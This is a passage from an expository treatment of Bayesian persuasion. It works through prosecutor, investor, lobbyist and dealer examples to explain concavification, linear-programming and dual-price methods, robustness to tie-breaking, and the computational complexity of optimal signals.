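The string touches v at 0 and 0.5, which are the two posteriors. The weight on 0.5 is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, leaving 0.4 for the posterior of 0. The splitting formula then gives the signal:

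- If the defendant is guilty, the investigation always points to guilt, since 0.6 × 0.5/0.3 = 1.
- If the defendant is innocent, it points to guilt with probability 0.6 × 0.5/0.7 = 3/7 and to innocence with probability 4/7.

No investigation does better, because the line 2q is never below v and its height at the prior is 0.6. The line passes through the payoffs at both posteriors, so splitting the prior between them achieves 0.6.

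| Investigation | Posteriors | Convictions | Convictions of innocent people | Just verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Full disclosure | 0 and 1 | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| Best for the prosecutor | 0 and 0.5 | 60% | 30% | 70% |

The judge knows that 70 per cent of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, yet still convicts 60 per cent of defendants. The judge is not making a mistake, because exactly half of those convicted are guilty. But verdicts are correct 70 per cent of the time with or without the investigation, so the judge gains nothing from it and the prosecutor gets all the benefit.

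The result depends on the judge's threshold. If the judge convicted at any belief in guilt of 0.4 or more, the best split would be 0 and 0.4, and the conviction rate would rise to 0.3/0.4, or 75 per cent. The judge would learn less, because a weaker case would be enough. If the threshold were 0.3, the judge would convict every defendant without any investigation, so the prosecutor would get a payoff of 1 but gain nothing from persuasion. Kamenica and Gentzkow show more generally that bringing the receiver's preferences closer to the sender's never lowers the sender's payoff from the best signal, although it can lower the gain over sending no signal.

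Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego tested a version of this example in the laboratory (*Rules and Commitment in Communication*, 2021). On average, senders and receivers responded to commitment in the direction the theory predicts. But when senders could commit fully and there were no limits on what they could say, they conveyed less information than the theory predicts, and some behaved as if they could not commit.

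### Choosing between two thresholds

The best belief to aim for is obvious when there is only one threshold, but with two the sender may have to choose between a likely modest success and a less likely large one.

Suppose a founder wants an investor to fund a project that both think will succeed with probability 0.3. The investor gets 0 by declining. A small investment gains 3 if the project succeeds and loses 2 if it fails, while a large one gains 4 or loses 6. If the investor believes the probability of success is q, the expected payoff is 5q − 2 from the small investment and 10q − 6 from the large one. The investor therefore declines when q is below 0.4, makes the small investment when q is at least 0.4 but below 0.8, and makes the large one when q is 0.8 or higher. The founder gets 0 if the investor declines, 1 from a small investment, and either 3 or 1.5 from a large one, depending on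 the case.

| Split of 0.3 | Weight on the higher posterior | Value if the top payoff is 3 | Value if it is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0 and 0.8 | 0.375 | 1.125 | 0.5625 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

With a top payoff of 3, the slope from belief 0 is 1/0.4 = 2.5 to the first threshold and 3/0.8 = 3.75 to the second, so the string goes straight to the second and passes above the first. The best split is into posterior beliefs 0 and 0.8, with a value of 0.375 × 3 = 1.125. The encouraging message always arrives if the project would succeed, and arrives with probability 0.107 if it would fail.

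With a top payoff of 1.5, the slope to the second threshold is 1.875, so the string touches v at 0.4 first. The best split puts the posteriors at 0 and 0.4 and has a value of 0.75. The founder can now be much less selective, sending the encouraging message with probability 0.643 even if the project would fail. If the top payoff is 2, both slopes are 2.5 and the founder is indifferent between the two targets.

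The lower posterior is 0 in all these cases, but it doesn't have to be. From a prior of 0.5 with a top payoff of 1.5, the string runs from 0.4 to 0.8, so the best split uses those two beliefs. The weight on 0.8 is 0.25, so the value is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 1.5 = 1.125. A founder who split 0.5 into 0 and 0.8 would get only 0.625 × 1.5 = 0.9375, which is less than the payoff of 1 from saying nothing.

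### When a signal helps

The gain from persuasion is V(p) − v(p), because the sender gets v(p) by revealing nothing. One can often tell whether this gain is positive without drawing V. The receiver's action at the prior is called the default action. If the receiver took this action at every belief, the graph of the sender's expected payoff would be a straight line that meets v at the prior.

If v is nowhere above this line, no signal helps the sender. The expected payoff from any split is at most the line's height at the prior, which is what the sender already gets without a signal.

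Now suppose v is above the line at some belief h, and the receiver strictly prefers the default action at the prior. Then a signal helps the sender. Because the preference is strict, the receiver still takes the default action if their belief moves slightly from the prior, away from h, to a belief l. The sender can split the prior between l and h. The payoff at l is on the line and the payoff at h is above it, so their average is above v(p). When such an h exists, Kamenica and Gentzkow say there is information the sender would share, since a sender who privately held belief h would want the receiver to hold it too. With finitely many actions, ties occur at only a few beliefs, so the preference is strict at almost every prior.

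At a prior of 0.3, the default action is acquittal and the line is flat at 0. An investigation helps the prosecutor because v is above the line at beliefs of 0.5 and higher. At a prior of 0.7, the default action is conviction and the line is flat at 1. Since v is never above 1, an investigation can't help, and full disclosure would cut the conviction rate from 100 to 70 per cent.

In this second case, the prosecutor gets a payoff of 1 without any signal. People sometimes misread the graph and credit the signal with V(0.7) = 1, or they keep using the formula for the best split, which gives an impossible conviction probability of 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. If V and v are equal at the prior, revealing nothing is optimal. Other signals may do equally well, such as one that splits 0.7 into 0.5 and 1, but none does better.

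The test for a positive gain may not apply when the prior is exactly at a threshold, because the receiver is indifferent there. If the founder starts at 0.4, saying nothing gives a payoff of 1. With a top payoff of 1.5, V(0.4) is also 1, so no signal helps. With a top payoff of 3, V(0.4) is 1.5, so the founder should risk losing the small investment and split the prior into 0 and 0.8.

The best split is easy to find when v is concave throughout or convex throughout. If v is concave, then V = v and no signal helps, because an average of payoffs at several beliefs is never higher than the payoff at the average belief. If v is convex, the string touches only the two ends, so full disclosure is optimal. Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, mention a simple case where full disclosure is optimal and another where silence is. If sender and receiver have the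 same payoffs, v is the highest of several straight lines and therefore convex, so the sender reveals everything. If their payoffs are exactly opposed, v is concave and the sender reveals nothing.

### Payoffs that depend on the state

When the sender cares about the truth as well as the action, the belief affects v in two ways, as Kamenica points out. It determines what the receiver does, and it also determines how much that action is worth to the sender on average. If the receiver's action at q gives the sender s_T when the state is true and s_F when it is false, then

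v(q) = q s_T + (1 − q) s_F.

A prosecutor might get 1 for convicting a guilty person, lose 0.5 for convicting an innocent one and get 0 for an acquittal. For q ≥ 0.5, v(q) = q − 0.5(1 − q), which rises from 0.25 at q = 0.5 to 1 when guilt is certain. The string now runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so full disclosure is best and is worth 0.3. The old split into 0 and 0.5 still leads to conviction 60 per cent of the time, but it is worth only 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. A prosecutor who counted every conviction as 1 would choose that split and get half the payoff of full disclosure.

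Another mistake is to average over the states using the prior. A conviction then appears to be worth 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.05, which wrongly suggests that the prosecutor should avoid convictions. The correct weights are the receiver's posterior beliefs when acting, because they match the proportions of guilty and innocent people among those convicted.

If convicting an innocent person is worth b to the prosecutor, the split into 0 and 0.5 has value 0.3 + 0.3b and full disclosure has value 0.3. The prosecutor therefore prefers to mix innocent and guilty defendants when b is positive and to separate them when b is negative.

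Kamenica and Gentzkow also consider a lobbyist who pays for a study to influence a politician. The politician wants the policy to equal the state ω. The lobbyist wants it to equal αω + (1 − α)ω*, where ω* is a fixed policy that the lobbyist's industry favours and α is between 0 and 1. Each loses the square of the distance between the actual policy and the one they want. If the state is either 0 or 1, the politician sets the policy equal to q, and expanding the square gives

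v(q) = (2α − 1)q² + terms that are linear in q or constant.

The linear and constant terms don't affect the choice of split, because their average is the same under every Bayes plausible distribution. The lobbyist should pay for a fully revealing study when α is above one half, since v is then convex, and for no study when α is below one half, since v is then concave. This choice doesn't depend on how extreme ω* is. In this model a lobbyist never wants a slanted study, although studies funded by industry often appear slanted. To explain the difference, Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that the intended audience may not be fully rational, that lobbyists may be able to distort the results afterwards, or that real payoffs differ from those in the model.

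### Why the best split leaves the receiver indifferent

After the message that points to guilt, the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. If the judge strictly preferred to convict, the prosecutor could get more convictions by having the investigation point to guilt for a few more innocent defendants, since the judge would still convict.

The graph shows why this happens more generally. Where the receiver's action doesn't change, v is a straight line. The string is also straight between the two posteriors, and it is never below v, so it can touch v in the middle of such a stretch only if the two lines coincide there. Unless they do, each posterior is either at the end of a stretch, where the receiver is indifferent between two actions, or at 0 or 1.

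The exception is when the lines coincide. A prosecutor who gets 1 for convicting a guilty person and 0 otherwise has v(q) = q from 0.5 upwards, and V(q) = q everywhere. Splitting the prior between 0 and any belief from 0.5 to 1 is worth 0.3, so an optimal signal can leave the judge strictly preferring to convict. This requires the prosecutor to be indifferent about convicting innocent people. Kamenica and Gentzkow exclude such coincidences by assumption. They then prove that if the receiver has finitely many actions and the sender gains from persuasion, an optimal signal leaves the receiver indifferent at every posterior that gives each state a positive probability.

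The posterior after an acquittal is 0 because acquittal is the worst action for the prosecutor in both states. If some of the people acquitted were guilty, the prosecutor could reveal their guilt and obtain more convictions. More generally, when a message leads to an action that is worse for the sender than every other action in every state, the receiver must be certain that the action is right. Otherwise the sender could reveal the states in which another action is at least as good for the receiver, and would prefer whatever the receiver did instead.

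Kamenica and Lin prove that, except for coincidental payoffs, the sender benefits from being able to commit if and only if every optimal signal leaves the receiver indifferent between two or more best actions after some message.

### If the receiver breaks ties against the sender

The prosecutor's 60 per cent conviction rate assumes that an indifferent judge convicts. If the judge acquits when indifferent, the split into 0 and 0.5 produces no convictions. V(0.3) is still 0.6, but the prosecutor can now approach it but not reach it. A posterior of 0.51 gives a conviction rate of 0.3/0.51, or 58.8 per cent, and one of 0.501 gives 59.9 per cent. To get a posterior of 0.51, the prosecutor needs an investigation that points to guilt for 41.2 per cent of innocent defendants, instead of 42.9 per cent.

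For the same reason, a best signal exists in this example only if the judge breaks ties in the prosecutor's favour. If the judge might acquit at 0.5, the prosecutor would do better with a posterior just above 0.5, and better still with one even closer to it, so no signal would be best. In equilibrium, where each side does the best it can given what the other does, the judge must therefore convict when indifferent. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024), in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, compare this to a game in which one person proposes how to divide some money and the other can only accept or refuse. In that game's equilibrium, the second person accepts an offer of nothing.

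Sometimes a small change in the posterior doesn't remove the tie. In an example from Lipnowski and colleagues, a judge can acquit a defendant, sentence him to life in prison or impose the death penalty. The judge regards the two sentences as equally good, but the prosecutor gets 1 from a life sentence, 0 from an acquittal and −1 from a death sentence. The prior probability of guilt is 0.25. If the judge breaks ties in the prosecutor's favour, splitting the prior equally between 0 and 0.5 gives the prosecutor 0.5 on average. If the judge breaks them against the prosecutor, the same split gives −0.5, and the prosecutor does best by revealing nothing and getting 0. More evidence of guilt doesn't help, because the judge is indifferent between the two sentences at every belief.

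Chen and Lin (2023), in *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, give an even simpler case with two equally likely states. The receiver gets 1 from taking the second action in the second state and 0 otherwise. The sender gets 1 only if the receiver takes the first action in the first state. Full disclosure gives the sender an expected payoff of 1/2 if the receiver breaks ties in the sender's favor and 0 if not, because the first action is never strictly best for the receiver, even when they are certain of the first state.

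Lipnowski and colleagues prove that ties do not matter if each action that is ever best for the receiver is *uniquely* best at some belief. The sender can then move the posterior slightly towards that belief, which breaks the tie in favour of the desired action and barely lowers the sender's payoff. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that every state has positive prior probability. They also show that the condition fails only for a set of receiver payoffs with measure zero, so payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy it with probability one. *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (2017) defines its solution as the payoff the sender can secure however the receiver breaks ties, but this choice makes no difference in typical problems.

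### Is the best split too fragile to use?

In practice, a sensible sender aims for a posterior slightly above the one that would leave the receiver indifferent, because nobody knows another person's threshold exactly and aiming too low is worse than aiming slightly too high. If the prosecutor aims for 0.5 and the judge's threshold is 0.51, he gets no convictions. If he aims for 0.51 and the threshold is 0.5, the probability of conviction is only about one percentage point lower than it could have been.

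The prosecutor can also use concavification to choose how high a posterior to aim for, by including uncertainty about the judge's threshold in v. Suppose the prosecutor thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Then v(q) is the probability that the threshold is at or below q, which rises from 0 at 0.4 to 1 at 0.6. The slope from (0, 0) to (q, v(q)) is largest at q = 0.6, so the best split is 0 and 0.6, and the conviction rate is 0.3/0.6, or 50 per cent. Not knowing the threshold lowers the conviction rate by ten percentage points, and a judge with a posterior of 0.6 will almost certainly strictly prefer to convict. Kamenica and Gentzkow use the same method for receivers with private information, and observe that this information smooths v, so the receiver is no longer indifferent in general.

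The receiver may also make mistakes. A posterior of 0.5 + ε makes convicting better than acquitting by 2ε for the judge. If mistakes cost the judge at most δ on average over all cases, then mistaken acquittals after this message can occur in at most a share δ/(2ε) of all cases. The conviction rate is therefore at least

0.3/(0.5 + ε) − δ/(2ε).

A larger ε lowers the first term but protects better against mistakes. The best ε is roughly 0.65√δ, and the conviction rate then falls short of 0.6 by roughly 1.55√δ. With δ = 0.001, the prosecutor should aim for a posterior of about 0.52 and can count on a conviction rate of about 55 per cent. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, find the same square-root relationship for a broad class of problems in which the receiver learns how to respond over many rounds, and show that it can't be improved in general.

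Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026) address the objection in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*. They prove that the sender's best value stays almost the same when the receiver's payoffs differ slightly from what the sender thinks exactly when the value is also unchanged if the receiver breaks ties against the sender. With two states and no duplicate actions, the value is robust in this sense exactly when some optimal split relies only on actions that are best for the receiver over an interval of beliefs, rather than at a single belief. The prosecutor's problem is robust because the judge convicts at every belief from 0.5 to 1.

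Their fragile example is a job candidate who is equally likely to be qualified or unqualified. The recruiter can reject the candidate, offer a short contract or offer a long contract, which are worth 0, 0.1 and 1 to the candidate. The recruiter is indifferent between the two contracts when certain that the candidate is qualified, and at any other belief the long contract is not the best choice. Full disclosure is worth 0.5 to the candidate if the recruiter breaks the tie in the candidate's favour. But if the recruiter values the long contract even slightly less, the recruiter never offers it, and every signal is worth less than 0.1 to the candidate.

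The most cautious choice for a candidate who doesn't know which case applies is to split the prior into 0 and 0.75, the lowest belief at which the recruiter offers a short contract. This guarantees about 0.067, whereas full disclosure guarantees 0.05. But if the recruiter would offer the long contract, the candidate gives up about 0.43 by splitting this way, so a candidate who wants to limit regret would not choose this split.

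Gradwohl and colleagues prove that fragile problems have measure zero, but they caution that no single margin of error is small enough for every problem and that some realistic situations are fragile because of their structure. For example, an official whose superiors punish wrongful approvals but overlook wrongful refusals may approve an application only when certain. Similarly, a venture-capital fund may be willing to lend half its money and invest the other half only at the one belief that makes it indifferent between lending and investing. If the entrepreneur likes this mixed arrangement best, the best split of the prior may depend on the fund choosing it, but a tiny change in the fund's payoffs can mean that the fund never does.

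## Finding the best split with three or more states

V is easy to draw with two states because beliefs lie along a line. With three states, a belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. The payoff v is a surface over the triangle, and V is the lowest concave surface that lies on or above it. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* draws V for one three-state example. With four states, the beliefs fill a solid, so plotting the payoff would require a fourth dimension.

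The two-state procedure also worked along the line from left to right, but beliefs in a triangle have no such order. *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience* (Lipnowski and Mathevet, 2015) points out that finding the concave closure at even one prior is a global problem, because the payoff at a distant belief may change the answer. Two methods work for any finite number of states. The first finds the best signal by linear programming, and the second assigns a number to each state and uses these numbers to prove that no other signal does better.

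The same example will do for both. A dealer sells a large machine and a small one, and earns a commission of 1 on either. The client's work may suit neither machine (state one), the large machine (state two) or the small machine (state three), and the prior is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The large machine is worth 2 to the client in state two and −3 otherwise. The small machine is worth 1 in state three and −1 otherwise, and buying nothing is worth 0. At belief q, the client expects 5q(2) − 3 from the large machine and 2q(3) − 1 from the small one. The client therefore buys the large machine if q(2) is at least 0.6 and the small one if q(3) is at least 0.5. These two conditions can't both hold. The dealer designs a trial, and the client sees the result.

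### A linear programme over recommended actions

The sender never needs more messages than the receiver has actions, so each message can recommend an action. The receiver follows the recommendation if no other action has a higher expected payoff given that message, a requirement called *obedience*.

Let x(ω, a) be the probability that the state is ω and the message recommends action a. Let s(ω, a) and r(ω, a) be the payoffs of the sender and the receiver from action a in state ω. The sender's problem is then to choose x to

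maximise Σ_ω Σ_a x(ω, a) s(ω, a)

subject to

Σ_a x(ω, a) = p(ω) for every state ω;

Σ_ω x(ω, a) [r(ω, a) − r(ω, b)] ≥ 0 for every pair of actions a and b;

x(ω, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action.

The first condition makes each row of the table of states and messages add up to the prior probability of its state. The second condition is obedience. The posterior after a recommendation of a is x(ω, a) divided by the total probability of that recommendation. This total is the same whichever action the receiver considers, so we can multiply both sides of the obedience condition by it and get a condition that is linear in x. A problem with a linear objective and linear conditions is called a linear programme, and standard software solves very large ones. Dughmi and Xu (2015), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, write the same programme with the signal itself, x(ω, a)/p(ω), as the unknown.

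The dealer's programme has nine unknowns, and only two of the obedience conditions turn out to matter:

x(3, small) ≥ x(1, small) + x(2, small);

2 x(2, large) ≥ 3 [x(1, large) + x(3, large)].

A recommendation of the small machine must therefore be right at least as often as it is wrong. Each unit of probability from state three can offset one unit from the other states, and each unit from state two can offset two thirds of a unit. State three has probability 0.2, so it offsets 0.2 of state one. State two has probability 0.3, so it also offsets 0.2. The trial recommends buying nothing for the remaining 0.1 of state one.

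| Recommendation | State one | State two | State three | Total | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small machine | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | (0.5, 0, 0.5) |
| Large machine | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | (0.4, 0.6, 0) |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| Prior | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | |

The dealer makes a sale with probability 0.9, compared with 0.5 under full disclosure. Dividing the entries by the prior gives the signal. If a machine suits the client, the trial always recommends that machine. If neither does, it recommends each machine with probability 0.4 and neither with probability 0.2. The client gains nothing from this trial, but would gain 0.8 on average from full disclosure.

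### Proving that a split is optimal with prices

The calculation with carried units is plausible, but it doesn't rule out a better split that mixes the states in some other way. To do that, give each state ω a price y(ω), and let the priced value of a belief q be Σ_ω y(ω) q(ω). Choose the prices so that

Σ_ω y(ω) q(ω) ≥ v(q) for every belief q.

Then no split of the prior can be worth more than the priced value of the prior. For any split into posteriors q_m with weights λ_m,

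Σ_m λ_m v(q_m) ≤ Σ_m λ_m Σ_ω y(ω) q_m(ω), by the condition on the prices;

Σ_m λ_m Σ_ω y(ω) q_m(ω) = Σ_ω y(ω) Σ_m λ_m q_m(ω), by changing the order of the sums;

Σ_ω y(ω) Σ_m λ_m q_m(ω) = Σ_ω y(ω) p(ω), because the posteriors average to the prior.

If a split and a set of prices give the same number, the split is optimal and no other prices give a smaller bound. The two numbers are equal exactly when each posterior in the split has a priced value equal to its payoff.

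For the dealer, take prices of 0, 5/3 and 2. A belief that leads to a sale of the small machine gives state three at least 0.5, so its priced value is at least 2 × 0.5 = 1. A belief that leads to a sale of the large machine has a priced value of at least 5/3 × 0.6 = 1. Every other belief has a payoff of 0, and its priced value can't be negative. The prices therefore satisfy the condition, and the priced value of the prior is

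0 × 0.5 + 5/3 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.9.

This matches the value of the split, so the dealer can't do better. The split is also the only optimal one, because the priced value equals the payoff only at the three posteriors in the table, and only one set of weights makes them average to the prior.

With two states, the prices are the heights at 0 and 1 of the straight line used to check a split in the previous section. The prosecutor's line is 2q, so the price is 0 for innocence and 2 for guilt.

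Following the economist David Gale, *The persuasion duality* (Dworczak and Kolotilin, 2024) explains the prices with a story about a producer. The states are raw materials and the prior is the producer's stock of them. Each posterior q is a recipe that uses the materials in fixed proportions and earns v(q). A wholesaler who wants to buy the whole stock has to offer prices at which no recipe earns more than its materials would sell for. The least the wholesaler can pay equals the most the producer can earn.

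### Finding the prices and using them

If we already have a candidate split, we can find its prices by setting the priced value of each posterior equal to its payoff. The dealer's three posteriors give

y(1) = 0,

0.5 y(1) + 0.5 y(3) = 1,

0.4 y(1) + 0.6 y(2) = 1,

so the prices are 0, 5/3 and 2. We then have to check the inequality at all other beliefs, since any three posteriors that don't lie on a line would give some set of prices. Full disclosure, for example, gives prices of 0, 1 and 1. At the belief (0.5, 0, 0.5) the priced value is 0.5, but the payoff is 1. Full disclosure is therefore not optimal, and the belief that fails the check is one that the dealer should use. Software that solves the linear programme usually reports the prices along with the solution, as the multipliers on the equations for the states.

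With finitely many actions, the check only has to cover finitely many beliefs. The receiver takes each action over a region of beliefs with flat sides, and v is linear inside that region. The gap between the priced value and v is also linear there, so it is smallest at a corner. The dealer's three regions have seven different corners: the three certain beliefs, (0.5, 0, 0.5), (0, 0.5, 0.5), (0.4, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.4). Some optimal split uses only corners, because v is linear in each region and the sender can therefore split any other posterior into the corners of its region without lowering the average of v.

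Lipnowski and Mathevet developed a version of this idea for a well-meaning adviser whose listener cares directly about what they believe. If v is convex on each of several regions that together cover all beliefs, the adviser only needs to consider beliefs that are corners of every region containing them. For example, a politician might lose standing in proportion to how far new evidence moves their belief from p, the belief they campaigned on. With two states, only the beliefs 0, p and 1 remain, so the politician should seek either full information or none. With many states and actions, there may be too many corners to list, and the linear programme over recommended actions is then the better method.

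The prices also show how the best value changes with the prior. If 0.01 of probability moves from state one to state three, the best value rises by 0.02, because the dealer makes a sale in the extra 0.01 of state three and can also sell in another 0.01 of state one. State one has a price of 0 because some of its probability is left over. The same prices still give an upper bound for other priors, but the bound may be too high. At (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) it is 1.1, but the probability of a sale can't exceed 1. A price of 1 for every state gives the correct value of 1 at this prior, and the dealer achieves it by putting equal weights on the posteriors (0.4, 0.6, 0) and (0.4, 0, 0.6).

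### When the lowest price bound equals V(p)

The inequality proved above is known as weak duality. Dworczak and Kolotilin's theorem covers the harder direction, in which the bound has to come all the way down to V(p). They assume that v is bounded and takes the higher value wherever it jumps, as it does when an indifferent receiver chooses what the sender prefers. The states can be finite in number or, more generally, form a compact metric space, such as a closed interval of numbers. Under these assumptions:

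- some split achieves V(p);
- the greatest lower bound on the priced value of the prior, over all prices that satisfy the condition, equals V(p);
- some prices achieve that bound exactly when V has *bounded steepness* at the prior, meaning that for some constant L, V(q) − V(p) is at most L times the distance from p to q for every belief q.

Suitable prices always exist when there are finitely many states and each has positive prior probability. The prior is then in the interior of the set of beliefs, and a concave function has a supporting plane at every interior point. This plane touches V at the prior and is nowhere below V, so it is nowhere below v. The prices are the plane's heights at the corners of the set of beliefs. Every optimal split can therefore be proved optimal by the method used for the dealer, even when v has jumps, as the dealer's does.

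This can fail at the edge of the set of beliefs. Take two states with v(q) = √q and a prior of 0. For any positive number a, the line a + q/(4a) is nowhere below √q, and its height at the prior is a. So the bound can be as close as we like to V(0) = 0, but it can't reach 0 because the line would have to be vertical there. Dropping any state with prior probability zero avoids the problem when there are finitely many states, but not when there are infinitely many, because then every prior is, in the relevant sense, at the edge. Dworczak and Kolotilin prove that prices still exist if v is Lipschitz, which means that the difference in v between any two beliefs is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them.

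They also use prices to determine when the two simplest signals are optimal. Full disclosure is optimal if the condition holds when each state's price is the payoff from certainty in that state. Revealing nothing is optimal if some prices satisfy the condition and the priced value of the prior is v(p). Both conditions are also necessary whenever optimal prices exist and every state has positive prior probability.

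### Why as many posteriors as states are enough

By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in d dimensions is also a weighted average of at most d + 1 of them. A belief over n states has n − 1 dimensions, because the last probability follows from the others. So if a set of posteriors averages to the prior, some n or fewer of them also do, though the weights may change.

If the split is optimal, the new weights don't change the sender's payoff. Each posterior in the split has a payoff equal to its priced value, so any weights that make these posteriors average to the prior give the sender the priced value of the prior, which is V(p).

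We can remove surplus posteriors directly from any split with finitely many posteriors. If there are more posteriors than states, we can find numbers c_m, not all zero, such that Σ_m c_m q_m(ω) = 0 for every state. Adding these equations over the states gives Σ_m c_m = 0. Changing each weight from λ_m to λ_m + t c_m therefore leaves the average posterior and the total weight unchanged. The sender's payoff changes by t Σ_m c_m v(q_m), so we choose the sign of t that doesn't lower it and increase the size of t until one of the weights reaches zero. Repeating this leaves at most n posteriors and a payoff at least as high as before. The 2026 revision of *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* notes that the posteriors in an optimal split can be affinely independent, so only one set of weights makes them average to the prior.

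The sender needs no more messages than there are states or actions, whichever number is smaller. *Harnessing Information in Incentive Design* (2025) uses this fact to solve a problem with two states by considering only two messages. It also follows that if the optimal split is unique, the receiver takes at most as many different actions as there are states. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) uses this result as a step in a proof.

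The dealer needs three messages. With only two, both can't lead to a sale, because the dealer would then sell with probability 1, and the probability of a sale can't exceed 0.9. If only one leads to a sale, the dealer does best by selling the large machine, which happens with probability 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The bound of n messages applies when the sender's only constraint is that the posteriors average to the prior, and extra constraints can raise it.

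### What is easy to compute and what is hard

If the states and actions are given as a list, the linear programme has one unknown for each state-action pair and can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Other problems become easy once they are converted to this one. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) makes this conversion for a sender who commits to payments and privately chooses at random between payment schemes. With n states and m actions, the sender needs at most n(m − 1) + 1 schemes.

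Finding the best split is difficult when there are too many states to list. If an investor is choosing between stocks that can each be one of three types, ten stocks give 59,049 states and thirty give about 200 trillion. Dughmi and Xu studied three versions of this problem.

Dughmi and Xu found a polynomial-time method that gives the exact optimum when the stocks are independent and have the same distribution of types. In their example, each of two stocks is equally likely to have low, moderate or high short-term returns, and only moderate stocks do well in the long term. The investor wants short-term returns, while the adviser wants the investor to hold a moderate stock. Full disclosure and silence each achieve the adviser's goal with probability 1/3. The best signal recommends the moderate stock if there is exactly one, and otherwise picks a stock at random. The investor is willing to follow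 it, and the probability rises to 5/9, the chance that at least one stock is moderate. Dughmi and Xu also give a simpler signal that reports on each stock separately and, if payoffs are never negative, achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best value.

When the stocks are independent but have different distributions, computing the best value is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to a large logic puzzle. Dughmi and Xu left open whether someone could still run the best signal one case at a time without computing its value.

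In the third version, the stocks can be related in any way, and the sender can only draw sample states from the prior. The sender can get within any chosen margin ε of the best payoff by solving the linear programme on a large enough sample, provided the receiver will follow recommendations that are up to ε worse than the best action. Dughmi and Xu prove that if the receiver will follow only recommendations of the best action, no method that uses a reasonable number of samples can guarantee a near-optimal payoff.

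The linear programme also depends on merging messages that lead to the same action, which can fail even with few states. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (2024) considers a receiver who may take any action that is close enough to the best. With two actions and three states, a sender who only recommends actions can lose half the achievable value. *Bayesian Persuasion with a Risk-Conscious Receiver* (Chen, 2026) studies a receiver who judges an action by its average payoff in the worst cases, for example the worst 5 per cent. An action that is best at two beliefs may then not be best at a belief between them. Chen restores the linear programme by giving each action one message for each linear piece of the receiver's payoff, and the problem can still be solved in polynomial time. But if a compact rule describes the pieces instead of a list, the problem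 becomes NP-hard, even with two actions and equally likely states. No polynomial-time method then exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Limits on the signal can make the problem harder. *Explainable Information Design* (2025) looks for the best signal that divides the states into a fixed number of groups and reveals only the group. Finding it exactly is NP-hard, but an efficient algorithm can get close. Jia, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Persuasion by Parts*, consider a receiver who cares about a sum of independent quantities, each reported by a source that can't see the other quantities. If a signal based on all the quantities together would persuade the receiver with probability V, their polynomial-time method persuades with probability at least V²/144, regardless of the number of sources.

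With several receivers, a lot depends on who sees what and how the sender's payoff combines their actions. In *Designing Information in a Forest* (2026), receivers pass on what they learn along the links of a network. For general networks, unless P = NP, no method can get within an arbitrarily small percentage of the best value in time polynomial in both the size of the problem and the accuracy required. This holds even if information travels along only one link and the sender's payoff is always 0, 0.5 or 1. *Persuading Stable Matching* (2025) shows that its problem is intractable in general, using the fact that messages must be public and many people act on them. When there are only a few states, though, it gives an algorithm that searches over signals with as many messages as states, which is enough by Carathéodory's theorem.

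## When only the average of the posterior matters

With many states, a belief is a long list of probabilities, so V has too many variables to graph. The problem is much simpler when the state is a number and the receiver acts only on its *posterior mean*, the average value of the state under the posterior. An example is an employer who hires anyone whose expected ability is high enough. If the sender cares only about what the receiver does, the sender's payoff is a function v(x) of the posterior mean x, which we can graph however many states there are. *Persuasion and Matching* contrasts this special case, in which both players' payoffs are linear in the state, with the general case, which economists understand far less well.

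### Why concavifying over means gives only an upper bound

The obvious next step is to concavify v(x) and read off the height at the prior mean. That can give too high an answer, as Kamenica and Gentzkow show with the states −1, 0 and 1. Their receiver loses the square of the distance between the action and the state, so the best action is the posterior mean. The sender gets the square of the action, so v(x) = x². (The paper prints the range of actions as 0 to 1, but the argument needs −1 to 1, so that the receiver can match a negative mean.)

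The concave envelope of v(x) = x² on [−1, 1] is 1 everywhere, but the sender cannot always get 1. A payoff of 1 requires the posterior mean to be −1 or 1 every time, so the receiver must always rule out 0, which no signal can achieve if the prior gives 0 any probability. With a prior of (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) over −1, 0 and 1, the best signal is full disclosure, because v is convex, and it is worth only 0.5.

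The error is to check only that the posterior means average to the prior mean, when the posterior beliefs themselves must average to the prior. Means of −1 and 1 with equal weights average to the prior mean of 0, but the beliefs that produce them average to (0.5, 0, 0.5), which is not the prior.

Concavifying over means still gives an upper bound on the sender's expected payoff, because the means from any signal average to the prior mean. It also shows whether any signal helps. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender gains from persuasion exactly when the string is above v at the prior mean. If it is, some set of beliefs whose means average to the prior mean gives the sender a higher expected payoff than no signal would. A signal can produce those beliefs with some small total probability and a single leftover belief the rest of the time. The leftover belief has the same mean as the prior,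 so it gives the sender the same payoff as no signal. In the example, the signal can produce either "certainly −1" or "certainly 1" half the time, and the leftover belief is "certainly 0".

### The condition on means and the integral test

A signal can produce a distribution of posterior means if and only if that distribution is a mean-preserving contraction of the prior distribution of the state. A contraction has the same mean as the prior and gives every convex function a weakly lower expectation.

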